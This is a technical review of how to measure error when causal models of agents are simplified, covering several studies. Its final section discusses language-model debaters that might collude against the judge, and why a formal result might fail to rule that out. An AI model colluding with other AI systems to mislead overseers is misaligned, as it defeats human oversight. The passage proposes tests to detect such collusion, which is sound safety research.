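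All these measures compare a single low-level result with a single high-level one, but a game can have several equilibria. In Hi-Lo, the merged model predicts a payoff of 2, while the two agents get 2 or 1 depending on the equilibrium, so the largest error is 1. If 96% of pairs reach the better equilibrium and the rest settle on the other, the average error is 0.04. Calculating the average requires knowing how often each equilibrium occurs, which the payoffs don't determine.

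### Errors that add up

People often simplify a model in stages, for example by merging citizens into regions and then regions into countries. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) argues that the total error should then be no larger than the sum of the errors at each stage. Otherwise, the final model could be a poor approximation of the original even if the error at each stage was small.

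A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, doesn't have this property. It is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the reference model, where p is the probability the reference model gives to an outcome and q is the probability the simpler model gives to it.

Rischel and Weichwald illustrate the problem with an example in which two air conditioners influence the temperature in a room. Each has 100 settings, and the temperature runs from 1 to 100. The first simplification deletes one air conditioner's influence, and the next deletes the other's. Rischel and Weichwald then compare the predictions when someone sets both air conditioners to 100.

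| Comparison | KL divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and first simplification | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| First and second simplifications | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full model and second simplification | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The KL divergences of the two stages sum to 0.61, but the divergence of the two stages combined is 1.52. The full model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, while the final model gives about 1% by the paper's formulas (the paper prints 0.01%). Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the divergence of each stage can be arbitrarily small while the combined divergence is arbitrarily large.

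The total error under their own measure is 0.37, which is below the sum of 0.42. The figures match the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and takes the worst case over all interventions.

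Rischel and Weichwald object to measuring error by the distance between states because the analyst has to decide how important each high-level variable is before knowing whether it is a good variable. They add that anyone who knows exactly what the model is for can test it on that task. But a measure that uses only probabilities ignores the size of a mistake. If the fleet sends out no boats, predictions of one boat and two boats have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from the truth, and both have infinite KL divergence because they give the actual outcome a probability of zero.

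With the distances Beckers and colleagues use, the bound on the total error depends on the order of the steps. If an exact abstraction comes first and an approximation with error α comes second, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies the difference between two predictions. Suppose a model of 100 people gets each person's action wrong by 0.01, and the distance between low-level states is the largest error for any one person. If the errors all have the same sign, a merged variable that records the total of the actions is wrong by 1, so k is 100. A merged variable that records the average action would be wrong by only 0.01.

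### Merging voters into countries

Jørgensen and colleagues measured the error of a merger in a simulated pollution game. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country votes on its own pollution level q. A citizen's utility is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries. The values of a, b and d differ between citizens. An intervention such as a tax or an advocacy campaign lowers each citizen's a, which starts between 0.35 and 0.65, by an amount between 0 and 0.1.

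The high-level model has five decision-makers, one for each country. Each country has a utility of the same form, with A, B and D in place of a, b and d. If every country plays a best response, its pollution is

q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B.

So α measures how much the country wants to pollute, and δ measures how strongly it cuts back when total pollution rises. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that interventions change α but not δ. They fit and test the model in three steps:

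1. For each country, they apply ten interventions that affect only citizens of the other countries. They plot the country's pollution against Q and fit a straight line, whose slope gives δ.
2. They train a neural network to serve as ω. It takes the reductions for all 1,000 citizens as input and returns α for each country. They train it on 1,000 random interventions to minimise the squared error of the predicted pollution levels.
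3. They test the model on 500 new interventions from the same distribution. They find the mean absolute error for each country and add up the five results.

The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that occur without an intervention.

They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make honest reporting worthwhile. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random chooses the country's level.

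| Voting rule | Error of the merged model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 89% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9% |

Total pollution under VCG is about 8.3 with every parameter at the middle of its range. The merged model's error for VCG is less than 1% of that total, and the baseline's is about 15%.

### Why the VCG merger is exact in theory

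The VCG rule adds up the citizens' utilities, which gives another function of the same form, where A, B and D are the sums of the citizens' values of a, b and d respectively. The country therefore behaves exactly like a single agent with the high-level utility.

An intervention changes only A, so δ stays constant, and the correct ω maps a decrease of 0.1 in any citizen's a to a decrease of 0.1/B in the country's α. The error of 0.062 comes entirely from the network's failure to learn this formula perfectly, so it is a rough estimate of the error that the fitting procedure adds when the merger itself has none.

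Median voting has no such formula for the whole country. Jørgensen and colleagues compute its equilibrium by starting every country at zero pollution and repeatedly moving each one part of the way towards its new median vote. If the same citizen remained the median voter after every intervention, the country would behave exactly like that citizen. But an intervention can change who the median voter is, and the new one may have a different δ, so δ may not stay constant as assumed.

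Under median voting, the merged model's error is 93% below the baseline's in the country with 412 citizens, but only 78% below it in the country with 107. This may be because a few individual reductions are more likely to change the median noticeably in a small country.

### Do low errors show that the countries are agents?

Jørgensen and colleagues treat the low errors for VCG and median voting as evidence that the collective-agency model works. The analysis below, which is not theirs, suggests that these errors alone are weak evidence.

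The problem is that some set of αs fits any outcome at all. To reproduce a given set of pollution levels, one sets

α = 2(q + δQ)

for every country. Suppose two countries emit 3 and 1, so Q is 4. If their δs are 0.5 and 0.25, then αs of 10 and 4 reproduce the outcome. If both δs are 0, αs of 6 and 2 reproduce it too. Any method of predicting pollution can therefore be rewritten as an ω for the high-level game, even if the countries are nothing like agents. A low error shows that a neural network can predict the outcomes, which might be true of many groups.

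The network also doesn't have to treat each country as a separate agent. It calculates every α from all 1,000 citizens' reductions, so a tax in one country can change the preferences attributed to another. The formal definition permits this because Jørgensen and colleagues put all the utilities into a single node. But if the countries are agents, a foreign tax should affect a country only through other countries' pollution, and the country's own α should stay the same.

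The test interventions are also quite uniform. For each intervention, the simulation draws an average reduction for each country and then varies the individual reductions around it. In a country of 100 people, the actual average typically differs from the intended one by about 0.0015, while the intended averages have a standard deviation of about 0.03. Most of the variation in the outcomes under VCG therefore comes from five numbers, the countries' intended averages, which makes the task fairly easy for a network with about 260,000 adjustable weights.

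Estimating δ is a better test of agency because it holds a country's preferences fixed and changes only what the others do. If the country is an agent with the assumed utility, the ten points should lie on a straight line. VCG guarantees a straight line, but median voting does not, and the published results for median voting don't include a measure of how well the line fits.

One could test the agency model more directly by varying what the network sees and whether its predictions go through the game.

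| What the network sees for each country | Output | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 citizens | α, then the game | Fit any outcome (the published design) |
| All 1,000 citizens | Pollution directly | Fit any outcome without assuming agents |
| The country's own citizens | α, then the game | Respond to other countries only through the game |
| The country's own citizens | Pollution directly | Not respond to other countries at all |

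If the countries are agents, the model in the third row should be about as accurate as the published one and clearly more accurate than the model in the last row. If the model in the second row is just as accurate as the published one, the game does not improve predictions of these outcomes.

The countries influence each other considerably, which gives the comparison an effect to detect. Under VCG with mid-range parameters, lowering a by 0.05 for everyone in the largest country cuts that country's pollution by about 0.75. The other four countries respond by polluting about 0.40 more in total. A network whose only inputs describe a country's own citizens, and which doesn't use the game, cannot predict this response.

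Another test would fix one country's pollution and let the others vote again. In the two-country example, suppose someone holds the second country's pollution at 0. With a δ of 0.5, the first country should increase its pollution from 3 to 3.33, while with a δ of 0 it should keep it at 3. Both values of δ fitted the original outcome perfectly, so only the new intervention distinguishes them. Jørgensen and colleagues want such models to answer this kind of question, and one of their examples is how country A would react to a policy in country B.

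A third option is to train the model on interventions in one country at a time and test it on interventions in all five at once. A model that has correctly learned each country's preferences should be able to combine them, while a network that has only learned patterns in the data may not.

None of these tests would cover games with several equilibria. In the voting game, each country's chosen pollution falls as total pollution rises, so only one total is consistent with all the choices. The game has a single equilibrium under VCG, under median voting, and for each set of dictators, so the experiment cannot produce the kind of failure that occurs in Hi-Lo.

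### Why the random dictator result is hard to interpret

Under the random dictator rule, the same intervention can lead to different outcomes depending on who decides. The merged model predicts a single pollution level for each country, so it cannot be right every time.

Comparing a model's error with the baseline's can be misleading. Suppose a country has two equally likely dictators, one who would choose a pollution level of 2 and one who would choose 6, and an intervention lowers these levels to 1.5 and 5.5. The baseline predicts the old average of 4, so its errors are 2.5 and 1.5. A model that has correctly learned the new average predicts 3.5, so its errors are 2 and 2. Both have a mean absolute error of 2, although only the model captures how the intervention changes the average. If the model had also fitted some noise in the training data, it could easily do worse than the baseline.

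Once the dictators are known, the merger is exact, because each country behaves like its dictator. A high-level model could therefore reproduce the whole distribution of outcomes by drawing a citizen at random for each country and using that citizen's α and δ. If τ_U matches the noise, the model's error would be zero under the measure of Beckers and colleagues, whereas the single forecast of 3.5 has an error of 2.

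Such a country doesn't have one stable goal, since its utility changes with the draw. But the figure of −9% doesn't measure this variation. Measuring it would require comparing distributions, as the exact definition of mechanised abstraction does. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that KL divergence may suit other applications better than squared error.

### Replacing an epidemic simulator

The voting experiment builds on Dyer and colleagues' work, which uses abstraction to replace slow simulations with faster surrogate models. Their low-level model is a grid of people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. In each round, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, where r is the infection rate. With a rate of 0.2 and two infected neighbours, the chance is 36%. Infected people recover at a fixed rate, and recovered people become susceptible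 again at another. A lockdown sets the infection rate to zero for several rounds.

The value mapping τ counts the people in each of the three states, and ω, a neural network, translates the simulator's rates into rates for the surrogate. Dyer and colleagues tried three surrogates: the standard differential equations for epidemics, a neural network, and a combination that feeds the equations' output into a neural network. They trained each surrogate with and without lockdowns in the training data, and tested it on 1,000 new runs. The table gives the surrogates' median squared errors in the paper's units.

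| Surrogate | Tests with lockdowns: trained without them | Tests with lockdowns: trained with them | Tests without lockdowns: trained without them | Tests without lockdowns: trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Neural network | 49.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Both | 18.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The tests "with lockdowns" draw from a mixture of interventions that includes lockdowns. Training on the same mixture reduced the error in these tests by a factor of 3 to 14. In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, but in the simulator the lockdown reduced them.

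Training with lockdowns made the surrogates less accurate when there was no lockdown. Dyer and colleagues call this a minor drop, which is fair for the two surrogates that contain a neural network of their own, but the error of the equations alone rose more than fourfold. The equations have no adjustable parts, so training can change only ω, which translates the rates in the same way with or without a lockdown. Improving the fit in one case can therefore worsen it in the other.

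This supports testing a merger on the interventions one plans to use it for, and including them in the data used to fit ω. It doesn't show that groups of decision-makers can be merged. The people in the simulator follow fixed rules and don't change their behaviour because they expect a lockdown or others are being careful. In the language of causal games, no mechanism node responds to another.

### Which measures detect a bad abstraction?

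A measure is useful only if it gives bad models worse scores than good ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems, each with a known correct high-level model. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, an electronic circuit, a computer processor and a small neural network. For each system, they built incorrect versions by changing one of the models, the mapping between them or the conditions.

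Measures that compared only the models' outputs, without interventions, often failed to distinguish good models from bad ones, as did measures based on how much information the variables contain. Measures based on causal abstraction did best. Méloux and colleagues recommend their own version, the causal abstraction error, which averages the errors over random interventions, including interventions on several variables at once.

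The measure also disturbs low-level variables that the high-level model leaves out. If such a variable doesn't matter, disturbing it should have no effect on the high-level outcome. Méloux and colleagues ran six controlled experiments, each with a subtle flaw in the high-level model. The versions of their measure that disturb the omitted variables detected all six flaws, and the other versions detected four. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure for neural networks, detected two.

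Including these disturbances would change how some earlier mergers are judged. The one-agent model of an actor-critic learner is a strong mechanised abstraction, but its causal abstraction error would include the effect of tampering with the critic. The same check would reveal the flaw in the model that treats a harbour lamp as an agent and leaves out the boat owner, because changing the owner's decision changes the lamp.

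For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to distinguish the good model from the bad one. Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one experiment, a small neural network ranks the numbers in a list, and the incorrect model is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens in one case out of 15 for a list of 15 numbers. The number of interventions needed to detect the error reliably grew in proportion to the length of the list and didn't depend on the complexity of the network.

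The number of random tests needed to find a merger's failure depends on how rare the failure is. If two agents with two actions each share a payoff, and the four payoffs are independent random numbers, the game has a 1/3 chance of having an extra equilibrium, as in Hi-Lo. Eight random payoff tables have a 96% chance of including at least one such game. But if a merger fails in only 1% of cases, an analyst needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of including one failure. The analyst also has to look for all the equilibria in each test, since a simulation that settles on the better one won't reveal the others.

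Méloux and colleagues also list as limits that a complicated enough mapping can still make a bad model pass and that all their high-level models are deterministic. None of the ten systems has agents that choose policies in response to each other, so the figure of 30 interventions may not carry over to games. In the voting experiment, even a perfect score on their measure wouldn't rule out that the network did all the computation.

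### Proposed tests on AI agents

Jørgensen and colleagues hope to apply their framework to groups of AI agents, but their paper proposes tests without running them. For agents that learn by trial and error, they suggest treating whole trained policies as the moves in a simpler game. Researchers would run the policies against each other, record the average payoffs in a table, and test whether the agents can merge in that game. This makes the analysis manageable for large neural networks, but the results cover only the policies in the table. It also leaves out agents that never settle on a policy, since agents learning at the same time can cycle through strategies forever.

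They also suggest looking for collusion in AI safety via debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters worked together towards some other goal, the judge could no longer rely on their arguments. More generally, one could ask whether a group of language-model agents that share messages or memory acts as if it had a single goal.

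Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16, which rules out non-trivial collective agents under certain conditions, could provide assurance that debaters are not colluding. But the assurance may be weak for language models whose weights no longer change. If an analyst treats the prompt as an observation, each model's policy is fixed, like that of the boat owner who reads the price off a board. If the proposition's other conditions also hold, it implies that the debaters do not form a non-trivial collective agent, even if their policies make them collude whenever they see a suitable prompt.

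To detect such collusion, the analyst has to treat changes in the prompts as interventions that the debaters respond to, or include training in the model. One test would change what each debater gains from winning, then compare a model with two opponents and a model with a single decision-maker on the new debates. As in the voting experiment, the researchers should restrict the shared goal before seeing the results.
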